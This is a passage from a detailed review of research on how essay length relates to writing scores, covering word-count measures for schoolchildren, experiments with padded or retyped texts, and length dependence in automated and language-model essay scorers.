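| Correct minus incorrect sequences | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| writeAlizer (one of two versions) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.54 | – |

Averaging several samples helped every method, and most of the gain came from the second and third samples. But total words averaged over five samples predicted the test less well than correct minus incorrect sequences from one sample. More samples reduce the effect of a bad day or an uninspiring prompt, so the remaining gap probably comes from what total words don't measure.

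The counts that include accuracy predicted later results well for the time they took. Among the fourth-graders, the state test, which then took two four-hour sessions, correlated at 0.67 with the same pupils' results three years later. Five short samples, totalling 15 minutes of writing, correlated with those later results at 0.53 when scored for correct minus incorrect sequences, but at only 0.27 when scored for total words.

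Matta and colleagues also examined screening, which requires a yes-or-no decision about each child. Given one child who reached the state's standard that year and one who did not, total words, averaged over five samples, would rank the two correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 87% for correct minus incorrect sequences and 50% for guessing. A school that screened by total words would therefore miss many children who needed help, or give help to many who didn't.

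### Beginners and older students

For a beginner, getting words onto the page is a large part of the task. A seven-year-old who writes 40 words in three minutes can probably handwrite and spell more automatically than one who writes ten. By secondary school, most students can fill a page if they want to, and they differ more in what they write than in how much they can write.

The data from Matta and colleagues fit this account. Second-graders and fifth-graders gave writing samples and took a state test two years later. With five samples, total words correlated with the test result at 0.43 for the younger group and 0.30 for the older one. For correct minus incorrect sequences, the correlations were almost the same in both groups, at 0.57 and 0.54. However, each group had only about 150 children, so the drop for total words could be due to chance, and the two groups took different tests.

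Counts predicted writing scores poorly in high school. *Criterion-Related Validity of Curriculum-Based Measurement in Writing With Narrative and Expository Prompts* (Mercer, Martínez and colleagues, 2012) covers all 163 tenth-graders at a rural American school, who wrote stories and explanatory texts and took a test of how fast they could copy a passage. No count explained more than 25% of the variance in state writing test scores, even in combination with copying speed. When copying speed was taken into account, the best predictor was the percentage of correct word sequences in the stories, a measure that does not reward writing more.

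Total words may not be the best choice even for beginners. Graham (2024), in *Examining the criterion validity of curriculum-based measurement of writing (CBM-W)*, compared the four counts with an official English test for 51 Taiwanese learners aged seven and eight. He found strong evidence for the validity of correct word sequences and moderate evidence for words spelled correctly, but no similar support for total words. This is one small study, and *A literature synthesis of curriculum-based measurement in writing for English learners* identified only six published studies that reported results for English learners separately.

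### Judging a text and tracking a child

Word counts can correlate much more strongly with the quality of the same text than with scores from a separate test. Mercer and Cannon collected ten-minute stories from 105 students with learning difficulties. Two raters repeatedly compared pairs of stories and chose the one with better-developed and better-organised ideas. Total words correlated with these quality ratings at 0.81 in the autumn and 0.80 in the spring, about as strongly as correct minus incorrect sequences did. About 30 of the students also had scores from a separate story-writing test, and total words correlated with those at only 0.34 and 0.44.

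The high figures partly reflect the students' wide age range, from grade 2 to grade 12. Older students tend to write longer and better stories, which raises the correlation when researchers pool the grades. If length and quality correlated at only 0.5 within each grade, but 60% of the variance in both lay between grades and the grade averages correlated perfectly, the pooled correlation would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A word count could therefore distinguish a typical second-grader's story from a typical twelfth-grader's but still be a poor guide to which of two classmates wrote the better story.

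A child's score also depends on the prompt. Winkes and Schaller had German-speaking pupils in grades 3 and 6 write five texts within a week, too short a time for their skills to change much. Lasting differences between pupils accounted for only 36% to 60% of the variance in scores. The largest other source was how well each prompt suited each child, which accounted for 44% of the variance among the younger pupils. No prompt was harder for everyone, so choosing an easier one would not remove this variation.

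If lasting differences between pupils account for half the variance in single samples, they account for 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/4), or 80%, of the variance in the average of four. Winkes and Schaller likewise found that two to four three-minute samples were enough to rank pupils with a reliability above 0.80 on most of the counts. They considered the method suitable for screening but not for tracking individual children.

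In principle, word counts should be better for tracking one child's progress than for comparing children. If Ben writes 20 words in September and 60 in May, his handwriting and spelling have probably become more fluent, but the same gap between two classmates may only mean that one writes more tersely. In practice, the growth has to be large enough to distinguish from the ordinary variation in a child's word counts.

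In Mercer and Cannon's study, the stories averaged 58 words in the autumn and 72 in the spring. Rated quality also rose, and both gains were about a third of a standard deviation. Suppose word counts have a standard deviation of 40, as they did in the autumn, and half the variance comes from temporary influences such as the prompt. The change in one child's count between two samples would have a standard deviation of 40 words even if the child had learned nothing, so a gain of 14 words would mean little. For the average change across 80 children, the standard deviation would be only about 4.5 words, so the same gain would be clear. A school could therefore use word counts to tell whether its pupils were improving as a group, but not to identify which pupils were improving.

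More writing samples make it easier to follow a single child's progress, especially a beginner's. McMaster, Du and colleagues (2011), in *Curriculum-Based Measures of Beginning Writing*, tested 85 first-graders weekly for 12 weeks and found that teachers need eight or nine samples to estimate a child's rate of growth reliably. Counts can sometimes detect growth that other measures miss. In *Scoring Methods for Progress Monitoring Using CBM in Early Writing*, 26 second- and third-graders with or at risk of a learning disability wrote twice a week for six weeks. The number of correct word sequences in their writing rose significantly, but their scores on a rubric that rated separate traits did not.

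The method failed with older students when Romig and Olsen tested 89 eighth-graders weekly for 11 weeks, giving them seven minutes to write each time. All four counts trended slightly downward. Growth rates from the odd weeks correlated only weakly with those from the even weeks, at 0.01 to 0.31. Romig and Olsen suggest that the students may have lost interest because they knew the results did not matter. They also suggest that better writers may have been becoming more concise, in which case a falling count could be a sign of progress. Earlier studies did detect growth in middle school over a semester or a year, so 11 weeks may also have been too short.

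*Effects of Writing Interventions on the Level and Trend of Total Words* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that both lessons in new writing skills and fluency practice increased the number of words students wrote per minute. The count is therefore useful for checking whether fluency practice has worked, but a higher count after such practice does not by itself show that the writing is better in other ways.

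### Is the simple count worth keeping?

Total words, like any count of length, can be scored quickly and consistently. An error also matters less in weekly monitoring than in an exam, since the teacher can check it against the next sample. Using counts this way may improve teaching too. Romig and Olsen describe a study of first- to third-graders in which instruction guided by such data had a large positive effect on a standard achievement test as well as on the counts. An error matters more when a screening result helps decide who gets special education, so the weak validity of total words is a serious drawback there.

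Many teachers are not convinced that word counts are a good measure of writing skill. Gansle and colleagues asked 335 elementary teachers to rate how well various measures indicated writing skill, from 1 to 7. Total words averaged 3.99, correct word sequences 4.50 and complete sentences 5.63. The teachers' own overall judgement of a text rated highest, at 5.89. Teachers with a lot of training in curriculum-based measurement rated total words no higher than those with little or none. Gansle and colleagues suggest that experience may have taught teachers that two texts with the same number of words can differ greatly in grammar and word choice.

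Automated scoring weakens the case for word counts based on their speed. The program writeAlizer, trained on seven-minute stories from grades 2 to 5, predicts human ratings of quality from many features of words, sentences and whole texts. In Mercer and Cannon's data, its scores still correlated closely with total words, at 0.91 in the autumn and 0.88 in the spring. But they also correlated with rated quality at 0.93 and 0.88, and the formula for partial correlation gives 0.79 and 0.62 when length is held constant. The scores therefore reflect a good deal about quality that a word count misses.

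The program's scores correlated only slightly better than total words with results on the separate story-writing test (0.44 and 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.44). With so few students, the difference could be due to chance. *AI SCORE*, a KU Life Span Institute project for students with learning disabilities in grades 5 to 9, aims to score content, organisation and style directly.

For now, automated scoring saves the most time when children type their writing. In both studies of writeAlizer, researchers first had to type up the handwritten texts, which takes far longer than counting the words.

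## Experiments that separate length from quality

Correlations between length and scores cannot show whether markers reward length itself or the additional ideas in longer texts. Finding out requires an experiment that varies length while holding quality constant.

Length is difficult to separate from quality in an experiment. Researchers can choose existing essays of equal quality and different length, but they need a trustworthy measure of quality to do so. They can pad or trim a single text, but padding may make it tedious and trimming may remove something useful. They can make the same words fill more of the page. They can also give writers more time, but that usually changes what they write as well as how much.

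### Essays with equal expert scores

Fleckenstein and colleagues followed their correlational study with an experiment on 84 trainee teachers at a university in northern Germany, none of whom had marked essays of this kind before. The essays came from the same half-hour TOEFL task. The researchers kept only essays whose two professional ETS raters had agreed on the mark, dropped those with rare extreme marks or unusual lengths, and divided the remaining 1,308 into thirds by length. Short essays had up to 261 words and long ones at least 319.

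Some combinations of length and quality were rare. Of the essays marked 2, 147 were short and only 15 were long, while of those marked 4, 22 were short and 218 were long. The researchers took five essays from each of the nine combinations, 45 in all, keeping word counts similar within each length group. Each trainee marked one essay from each combination, using the professionals' scale of 0 to 5. The table gives the trainees' average marks.

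| Expert score | Short | Medium | Long | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (weak) | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| 3 (middling) | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 | 3.01 |
| 4 (strong) | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| All scores | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 | |

The trainees broadly agreed with the experts about quality but gave shorter essays higher marks, which the researchers had not expected. Most of the difference came from the weak essays, where short ones scored 0.84 higher than long ones, compared with 0.19 higher among middling and strong essays.

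### The problem with matching on scores

The obvious conclusion is that trainees are biased against long essays. It follows only if the expert scores are themselves free of length bias. Suppose the experts add half a mark to a medium-length essay and a whole mark to a long one, whatever the essays contain. Three essays that all received a 3 would then differ in merit:

| Essay | Merit | Experts' bonus for length | Expert score | Mark from an unbiased trainee | Mark from a trainee with half the experts' bias |
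|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

A long essay needs less merit than a short one to get a 3 from these experts, so a trainee with no length bias will seem to penalise length. So will a trainee who rewards length, but less than the experts do. The experiment therefore measures only how much more or less the trainees reward length than the experts do. Between short and long essays, the trainees' reward for length was 0.41 marks smaller than the experts'. The trainees had no bias if the experts' bias was worth exactly 0.41 marks, and they favoured long essays too if it was worth more.

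A bias of that size is possible. In the correlational study, 100 extra words went with about 0.36 more marks among equally proficient students. If that whole difference was bias, unbiased trainees would produce the 0.41 gap if the long essays were about 115 words longer than the short ones. That difference in length is plausible given the cut-offs of 261 and 319 words.

A fixed bonus for length can't explain why the gap was much larger among weak essays. The experts may have given weak writers extra credit for writing more, or the trainees may have marked long, error-filled texts especially harshly. The gap could also come from the particular essays used. The figure for long, weak essays is based on five texts, and the statistical test allowed for differences between raters but not for the chance that those five were unusually bad. Random errors in the expert scores are a less likely cause.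 Long essays usually score well, so a long essay with a 2 is more likely than a short one to have been marked too low by accident, and the trainees should then have rated it higher.

Fleckenstein and colleagues called the matching problem the most important limitation of the experiment. But they thought it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained professionals, whose marks they considered the best available measure of writing quality. They thought that professionals reward length, to some extent appropriately, and that trainees undervalue it. They suggested that many language teachers see foreign-language writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and expect longer texts to contain more of them. The trainees may also have underestimated how hard it is to write a long essay in half an hour, since comparable exams in German schools usually last closer to 90 minutes.

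Raters' expertise is limited evidence that they are judging quality rather than length. Training teaches raters to agree with one another, and they can agree on a preference for length as easily as on anything else.

### Novice and experienced raters

Comparisons of novices with experienced raters also give some reason to doubt that experience removes length bias. Attali (2016), in *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, recruited people online and trained them for about half an hour on 20 essays, telling them the correct mark after each one. Fourteen of those who passed went on to mark 100 essays that 16 experienced raters had also marked. The novices' marks correlated slightly less strongly with essay length than the experienced raters' marks did. According to Fleckenstein and colleagues, Barkaoui found the same in 2010.

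Experienced and novice raters' marks did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the students' results on a second essay or on a test of reading and reasoning. More random error in the novices' marks would have lowered these correlations along with all the others. Experienced raters' marks should have predicted the results better if the raters had learned to recognise a real skill from length, and worse if they had only acquired a bias. With only 30 raters, Attali could have missed a small difference in either direction.

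The content of the training may matter more than experience. In a study presented at the International Writing Across the Curriculum Conference (2012), 20 English teachers marked the same 42 timed essays. Length explained 51% of the variance in marks from high school teachers not trained in the marking guide, and 36% for those who were. For college teachers, the figures were 41% and 38%. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that Bejar proposed training raters on sample essays that vary in length at every score level, including short essays with high marks and long ones with low marks.

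None of these comparisons involved changing the essays, so they can show that one group relies on length more than another, but not how much either group should have relied on it for those essays.

### Padding the same text

Powers recommended experiments on length in the 2000s, as did Kobrin and colleagues, but researchers seem to have run few in which people mark padded or trimmed versions of the same student essay.

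Two German studies come fairly close to separating length from quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues report that Birkel and Birkel (2002) compared teachers' grades for short, medium and long texts with many or few spelling mistakes. Osnes (1995) looked at length and handwriting. Longer texts got better grades in both studies, and spelling and handwriting also affected the grades. However, a longer text with the same number of spelling mistakes can still contain better ideas, so such a result shows bias only if the content also stays the same. Eckes reports that 88 primary school teachers in Birkel and Birkel's study graded the same essay with no real agreement.

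The clearest test of padding used peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess each other's papers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues wrote longer versions of ten reviews from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, without adding substance. They repeated section headings as introductory sentences, restated the summary in other sections, spelled out the answers to multiple-choice questions and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. The researchers then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. These evaluators had the paper but had not seen the original reviews beforehand.

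On a scale from 1 to 7, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If we pick one rating of each version of a review at random and split ties evenly, the padded version wins 64% of the time, compared with 50% if padding made no difference. Senior reviewers, who oversee the assessment of many papers, also rated the padded versions higher, by 0.39 points, though this estimate is less certain because there were only 124 of them.

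The evaluators also rated four separate qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised the rating for coverage by 0.83, for constructiveness by 0.37, for supporting evidence by 0.31 and for understanding of the paper by 0.25. The evaluators apparently took the amount of text as a sign of completeness. Part of the gain in coverage is arguably justified, since a copied abstract does make the summary fuller. The gain in constructiveness is harder to justify, because repetition gives authors no new advice.

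This is strong evidence that length can raise a score, but the effect was modest for the number of words added. The variances that Goldberg and colleagues estimated for ordinary reviews imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so 487 words of padding raised the rating by 0.43 standard deviations, or about 0.09 per 100 words. In the TOEFL essays, 100 extra words went with marks about 0.5 standard deviations higher among equally proficient students, over five times as much. The comparison is rough because the texts and readers were different and padding may help less as a text grows. Still, it suggests that longer essays earn much of their extra credit for the content of the added words.

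The evaluators were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, and they might have read more carefully if a prize had depended on the result. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to essay markers, who follow a detailed marking guide but have to work quickly.

Goldberg and colleagues published their trial in a journal in 2025. More recent work on padding has shifted to testing software, including language-model judges. For example, *WarrantScore* (2026) lengthened 1,000 peer reviews to check whether automatic measures of review quality would give the original and longer versions similar scores.

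In *The Impact of Test Length on Raters’ Mental Processes*, Nikmard and Tavassoli (2023) had 12 learners of English write essays of 200, 250 and 300 words, and asked three raters to explain their marks aloud. The raters mentioned much the same criteria at every length, and the researchers concluded that test developers need not worry about length influencing scores. But each learner wrote the three essays on different topics, so topic varied along with length. Raters may also be influenced by length without realizing it, and so not mention it.

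### Making a text look longer

Readers may respond to how much of the page a text fills. Kobrin and colleagues saw a hint of this in SAT essays that reached a second page. Typing out a handwritten essay tests this more directly, because the typed version usually looks shorter but has the same words.

*A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993) reviews two experiments in which raters scored the same essays in handwritten and typed form. In one, typed copies of 300 handwritten essays scored 0.3 points lower than the originals on a six-point scale. *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Farnum, Fowles and colleagues, 1992) reported the other, an ETS study in which 32 students each wrote one essay by hand and one on a word processor, and raters marked both essays in both forms. The handwritten versions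 scored higher. When the researchers double-spaced the typed versions and warned raters about the difference in apparent length, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The warning and the spacing changed together, so we can't tell which helped, and later research did not consistently confirm that wider spacing reduces the gap. Typed essays might also lose marks because poor handwriting hides spelling and punctuation mistakes that are obvious in print. Some raters also said they expected more of typed work and sympathised with students who wrote by hand.

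Wolfe and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 157 essays by tenth-graders, and the results suggest that apparent length is not the main explanation. Typed copies of handwritten essays again scored lower than the originals, but so did handwritten copies of typed essays, even though looking longer should have helped them. Both kinds of copy scored about a quarter of a point lower, for reasons that remain unclear.

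### Giving writers more time

Some experiments give writers the chance to produce more by varying the time limit. Powers and Fowles (1997), in *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, studied 304 volunteers who had taken the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60, and the researchers varied which topic and which time limit came first. The extra time raised scores by 0.9 points on a scale from 2 to 12, or 0.43 standard deviations. Self-described slow writers gained no more than fast ones.

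Extra time lets writers plan, correct and develop their ideas as well as add words, so the higher scores may have been fully deserved. Powers and Fowles also compared the scores with other signs of writing ability, such as course grades and samples of coursework. The correlations were about the same for both time limits, which they took as evidence that the meaning of the scores had not changed. But the correlations would also stay the same if every writer gained 0.9 points by adding empty sentences, so this result doesn't rule out a reward for padding.

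The experiment compared average scores, so it does not show whether length predicts marks less well when writers have more time, as Perelman's pooled figures suggest. More time does not always raise scores, either. Powers and Fowles cite earlier studies in which essays students wrote at home over days or weeks scored little or no better than essays written in class.

Duolingo, which makes an online English test, compared time limits of 5 and 20 minutes for adults writing in English as a second language. Given four times as long, they wrote about twice as many words, but their scores rose only slightly. If raters rewarded length itself, doubling it should have raised scores considerably, especially since the raters held the five-minute texts to the same expectations as the longer ones. Scores under the two limits were about equally reliable and agreed equally well with results from other English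 tests. Duolingo does have an interest in showing that short tasks work.

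## Automated essay scorers and their dependence on length

Most automated essay scorers learn to mark from essays that people have already marked. If the human marks are biased towards long essays, a program that reproduces them well will be too. For years critics complained that such software did little more than count words. But in recent tests on one large set of American school essays, language models' scores followed length much less closely than human marks did.

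### The first versions of e-rater

ETS began scoring essays with its program e-rater in 1999. According to Burstein and Chodorow in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, the developers left out direct measures of length because the guide for human raters did not list length as a criterion. The program's scores still followed length. In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) tested the 1999 version on TOEFL essays and found that it explained little of the variance in human marks beyond what length alone could predict.

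Fleckenstein and colleagues report from the same study that the number of words and its square alone explained 53% of the variance in human marks (R² = 0.53). Including the square lets the predicted mark follow a curve, so an increase from 100 to 200 words can add more than an increase from 400 to 500. Marks predicted this way correlated with the human marks at about 0.73.

A program can track length without measuring it because many other counts grow with the text. Suppose one feature is the number of linking words such as "because" and "therefore". A 400-word essay has room for twice as many as a 200-word essay, so this count will predict marks partly because it reflects length. The first e-rater had more than 60 features, and a statistical procedure kept those that best predicted the human marks. That procedure would not have screened out features that worked mainly as substitutes for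 a word count.

The 2001 version predicted human marks significantly better and depended less on length. Chodorow and Burstein attributed this to its greater reliance on topical content and on the complexity and variety of the vocabulary. They also checked whether length explained the score differences between native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. After controlling for length, the human scores and the 2001 version's scores still showed the same pattern of differences between the three groups. Something besides length therefore affected both sets of scores, although this doesn't show that the differences were fair.

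### Error rates and "development" in e-rater V.2

The next version, which Attali and Burstein described in 2006, had only ten features. They wrote that they had taken great care to make these relatively independent of length, and they largely succeeded with the features that measure errors. Longer essays contain more errors, so the program counts those in grammar, usage, mechanics and style separately and divides each count by the number of words.

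Long essays still have a small advantage. The program takes the logarithm of each error rate, and since zero has no logarithm, it first adds one to every error count. A flawless 200-word essay therefore has a rate of 1/200, the same as a 400-word essay with one mistake (2/400), while a flawless 400-word essay has a rate of 1/400. Attali and Burstein pointed out this side effect themselves.

Two other features, "organization" and "development", depend more on length. The program divides an essay into discourse elements, such as a thesis, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. The organization feature compares these elements with a minimal five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. Missing elements lower the value, but a fourth main point doesn't raise it. Development is the average length of the elements.

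Together, these features nearly determine the word count. If every word belongs to an element, the number of elements multiplied by their average length is the total number of words. A student who pads each of eight 25-word elements to 50 words turns a 200-word essay into a 400-word one. This leaves organization unchanged and doubles the average length used to calculate the development feature.

The models' weights fit this account. Attali and Burstein fitted models to more than 25,000 essays from ten sources, including school grades 6 to 12 and the GMAT, a business school admission test. On its own, development correlated with human marks at less than 0.4 in every source. Yet organization and development generally received the largest weights, and for seventh-grade essays they made up 53% of the total. We would expect a weak predictor to gain weight if it helped another feature stand in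 for length. The two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of marked essays on the same topic averaged only 15% of the total weight.

### Perelman's critique and the developers' reply

Perelman argued that e-rater equates length with development. "A horde of rambling unconnected sentences does not develop an idea," he wrote. His best evidence came from ETS itself, where Attali and Powers found in 2008 that organization and development correlated so strongly with word count that it could replace both. Perelman also objected to the two features for vocabulary level, which favour long words and rare words. In his view, e-rater counts words perfectly but errors imperfectly, so it really measures whether a student can write a lot with few mistakes.

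Fleckenstein and colleagues cite more direct evidence that automated scorers depend on length. In an analysis of essays from NAEP, a national test of American schoolchildren, standard e-rater models gave length even more weight than human raters did.

A property of regression helps explain how a program can exaggerate the preference it learns from people. Suppose developers fit a scoring formula to human marks by ordinary regression, and its features include length or add up to it. The formula's errors will then be uncorrelated with length in the essays used to fit it, and its scores will correlate with length at:

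r(program, length) = r(human, length) / r(program, human)

If human marks correlate with length at 0.7 and with the program's scores at 0.8, the program's scores correlate with length at 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. Human marks also reflect qualities that the program cannot measure, such as whether an argument makes sense. The program's scores leave out whatever part of those qualities is unrelated to its features, so length accounts for a larger share of the variation in its scores than in human marks. Better agreement with human marks brings the program's correlation with length closer to the human one, but never below it.

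Attali and Burstein accepted part of the criticism, since they had themselves called a length-only scorer "not valid" despite its close agreement with human raters. But they blamed the way scorers were validated rather than automated scoring itself. They reasoned that if a word counter can match human marks on single essays, such agreement is not enough to validate a program. They also argued that human raters are too fallible to be the ultimate standard.

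They preferred to test whether scores stay consistent when the same student writes on another topic. Almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12 had each written two essays. By this measure, e-rater was as reliable as two human raters together, since its scores on the two essays correlated at 0.59 and the average of the two raters' scores correlated at 0.58.

However, a word counter might pass this test too, since students who write a lot on one topic probably write a lot on the next. Attali and Burstein also estimated that human and e-rater scores would correlate almost perfectly if both were free of random error. This suggests that the human raters and e-rater were measuring nearly the same thing, but it doesn't show that they were measuring writing quality. Averaging the scores of many raters reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a preference for length that all the raters share.

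A better test is to compare scores with other evidence of the students' writing ability, but Attali and Burstein knew of only two studies that did this. In one, scores from a rival program, Intellimetric, correlated with teachers' judgements and a multiple-choice writing test about as well as human scores did. In the other, e-rater scores correlated somewhat less well than human scores did with writing done outside the test. Neither result suggests that the programs measured writing better than the human raters they imitated.

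### Neural scorers without a length feature

In the 2010s, researchers began training neural networks to score essays directly from the text, without features specified by developers. These networks have no explicit length feature, but they can still learn to use length. Jeon and Strube tested how much length information could contribute to scoring in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (2021).

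Many of these networks process an essay word by word, produce a set of numbers for each word and average the results. Averaging divides the sum by the number of words, which removes much of the information about length. Jeon and Strube instead divided the sum by the average length of all essays on the same topic. If that average is 400 words, the numbers for a 200-word essay are about half their usual size, and those for a 600-word essay are about one and a half times their usual size. This makes it easy for the network to distinguish short essays from long ones.

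They tried this on the original ASAP essays, from an essay-scoring competition that predates ASAP 2.0, where length correlated with marks at 0.70 on average. The change raised the simple network's QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, about the same as the 0.764 that more complicated neural scorers achieved. On TOEFL essays, where the correlation was 0.59, the change made no real difference. The network put 64.2% of essays in the right one of three levels before the change and 64.0% after it, compared with 66.7% for the more complicated scorer.

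Jeon and Strube suggested that length might explain some of the complicated networks' success on ASAP. This is possible, but two scorers can agree equally well with human marks for different reasons. About 70% of the overall gain came from one of the eight topics, where QWK rose from 0.536 to 0.706. This was the only topic where marks correlated rather weakly with length. The wide scale of marks on that topic may have contributed to the rise, so the overall gain is not a reliable measure of how much length matters.

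When Jeon and Strube built their scorer on XLNet, a pretrained language model, adding length information barely changed its performance on either the ASAP or the TOEFL essays. They then added a measure of content that compares each essay's words with those of weak, middling and strong essays. QWK on ASAP rose to 0.786, and accuracy on TOEFL rose from 71.8% to 72.8%. This measure may still depend on length, because a short essay leaves out more of the words that strong essays use.

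### Language models and the length-only baseline

A general-purpose language model can mark an essay using only instructions, the marking guide and the text, without training on human marks. The regression effect that exaggerates length therefore doesn't apply, unless the model's training data included the essays and their marks.

In November 2026, Rangel and Davalos reported tests of 18 open-weight models on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0. The median rank correlation between a model's scores and essay length was 0.42, and the highest was 0.51. The correlation for human marks was 0.73.

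The models gave short essays higher marks than people did and long essays lower ones. In the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words), the median model's marks were 0.52 above the human marks. In the longest fifth (at least 478 words), they were 0.78 below. Average human marks rose from 1.88 in the shortest fifth to 4.07 in the longest, a difference of about 2.2 on the six-point scale. Subtracting the models' errors from this difference implies that their marks rose by only about 0.9.

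Part of this is because the models compressed their scores into a narrower range than human raters did. 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores, and the median model's scores were 0.62 times as spread out as the human ones. If compression were the only difference, the gap between the shortest and longest essays would still be about 1.4 marks. Compression would also have little effect on a rank correlation, so it cannot explain the fall from 0.73 to 0.42.

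The best open-weight model reached a QWK of 0.604, below the 0.70 usually required for operational scoring. Rangel and Davalos then tried calibration. They used 100 human-marked essays to learn where each mark should begin on a scorer's scale, applied those boundaries to the other 900, and repeated this with 40 random splits. The table gives the results of calibrating the average score of the three best models, the logarithm of the word count, and a combination of the two.

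| Scorer | QWK with human marks | Essays with a human 5 or 6 that also got a 5 or 6 | Scores off by two marks or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.575 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Three models, calibrated | 0.621 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Length alone, calibrated | 0.688 | 58% | 6.1% |
| Three models and length, calibrated | 0.758 | 71% | 3.2% |

The figure for the best model is below 0.604 because the researchers chose the model again for each split, using that split's 100 marked essays. For comparison, two human raters agreed at 0.745 on the full dataset.

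One of the splits shows how the combined scorer works. Its formula was:

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average of the three models' scores) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

All three models gave a 3 to an essay of 610 words. The natural logarithm of 610 is 6.41, so s = −6.91 + 1.71 + 8.91 = 3.71. Rangel and Davalos give 3.68, presumably from unrounded coefficients. The boundaries between marks were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. The score is above the first three, so the essay received a 4, compared with a human mark of 5.

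Length therefore moved the score in the right direction, but a school using this scorer would be accepting that length can outweigh the models' ratings. Doubling an essay's length adds 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96, to s, as much as raising the models' average by 1.7 marks. Suppose all three models give a 4 to an essay half as long, with 305 words. Its s would be 3.68 − 0.96 + 0.57 = 3.29, which earns a 3. The shorter essay would get a lower final mark than the longer one, even though all three models rated it higher.

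### How far the word count really wins

Comparing the calibrated word count (0.688) with the best uncalibrated model (0.604) somewhat favors the word count, because a word count can only be turned into marks by calibrating it on human-marked essays. With equal calibration, the models reached 0.621, still 0.067 below the word count. The gap wasn't only a matter of scale, since the word count correlated with human marks at 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the median model's scores.

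The models' scores nevertheless reflected more than length. With length held constant, their median correlation with human marks was 0.36, and the correlation was positive for every model. This is why combining the scores with length worked better than using either alone.

The combined scorer's 0.758 is slightly higher than the 0.745 agreement between two human raters, but the figures may not be comparable. The human figure compares one rater with another, while the scorer's figure compares its predictions with the dataset's official mark. If that mark averages two raters, it contains less random error than one rater's mark and is easier to predict. If we treat QWK as a correlation, 0.758 against such an average corresponds to about 0.71 against a single rater.

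The ranking may also be different for stronger models. Rangel and Davalos tested four proprietary models from Anthropic. Without calibration or a word count, the best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, reached a QWK of 0.748, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734. Both scores are above the calibrated word count and close to human agreement. But they scored only 50 essays, and the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85. The best open-weight model on the same 50 essays reached 0.610, but only 0.502 on the full 1,000. So it is too early to rank the proprietary models against the word count or to say that a word count beats language models in general.

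How well a word count predicts marks also depends on the assignment. When Rangel and Davalos calibrated it on six topics and applied it to a seventh, it averaged 0.67, but it fell to 0.49 on essays about car-free cities. These were the longest essays in the sample, with a median of 436 words, but their marks were about average. Boundaries learned from shorter essays would have made most of them look better than they were. Adding length made scoring worse on that topic, where the combined scorer reached 0.63 and the best model reached 0.70 without length.

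### Results from three sets of essays

The same contrast between people and models appeared earlier in 2026, but on only one of three datasets. The correlations in the table come from *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, which compares human marks with scores from Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Dataset | Marks | Human marks and length | Model scores and length |
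|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One holistic mark | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Content, organisation, language | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion and five language traits | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, the model's scores followed essay length much less closely than human scores did. On DREsS, they followed it about as closely as human scores did. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the model's scores followed length more closely than human scores did.

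The researchers concluded from the ASAP 2.0 result that the model seemed to follow the content criteria in the marking guide more strictly, whereas people tended to confuse length with quality. The ELLIPSE result is hard to reconcile with this. Five of its six traits concern language, such as grammar and vocabulary, so a scorer following the criteria has little reason to reward length. Human raters mostly didn't, but the model's scores rose with length. ELLIPSE essays vary more in length than those in ASAP 2.0, so a narrow range of lengths doesn't explain the weak link between length and human scores.

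Human raters' dependence on length varied greatly with the task, from 0.18 to 0.71, while the model's stayed between 0.33 and 0.47. The model's scores seem to have been moderately linked to length whatever it was marking. That link can look too strong or too weak, depending on which human marks we compare it with.

### Fault or correction?

The models' scores may correlate weakly with length on ASAP 2.0 because the models overlook the development in long essays or because they avoid a human bias toward length. They may also judge much the same qualities as people but make more mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to length weaken a scorer's correlation with length, as they do its correlation with everything else. A program that marked at random would have a correlation of about zero with length, so a weak correlation alone does not show that a scorer has learned to ignore verbosity.

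The published figures allow a rough test. If a model judged the same thing as human raters, and its extra errors had nothing to do with length, we would expect:

r(model, length) = r(human, length) × r(model, human) / reliability of human marks

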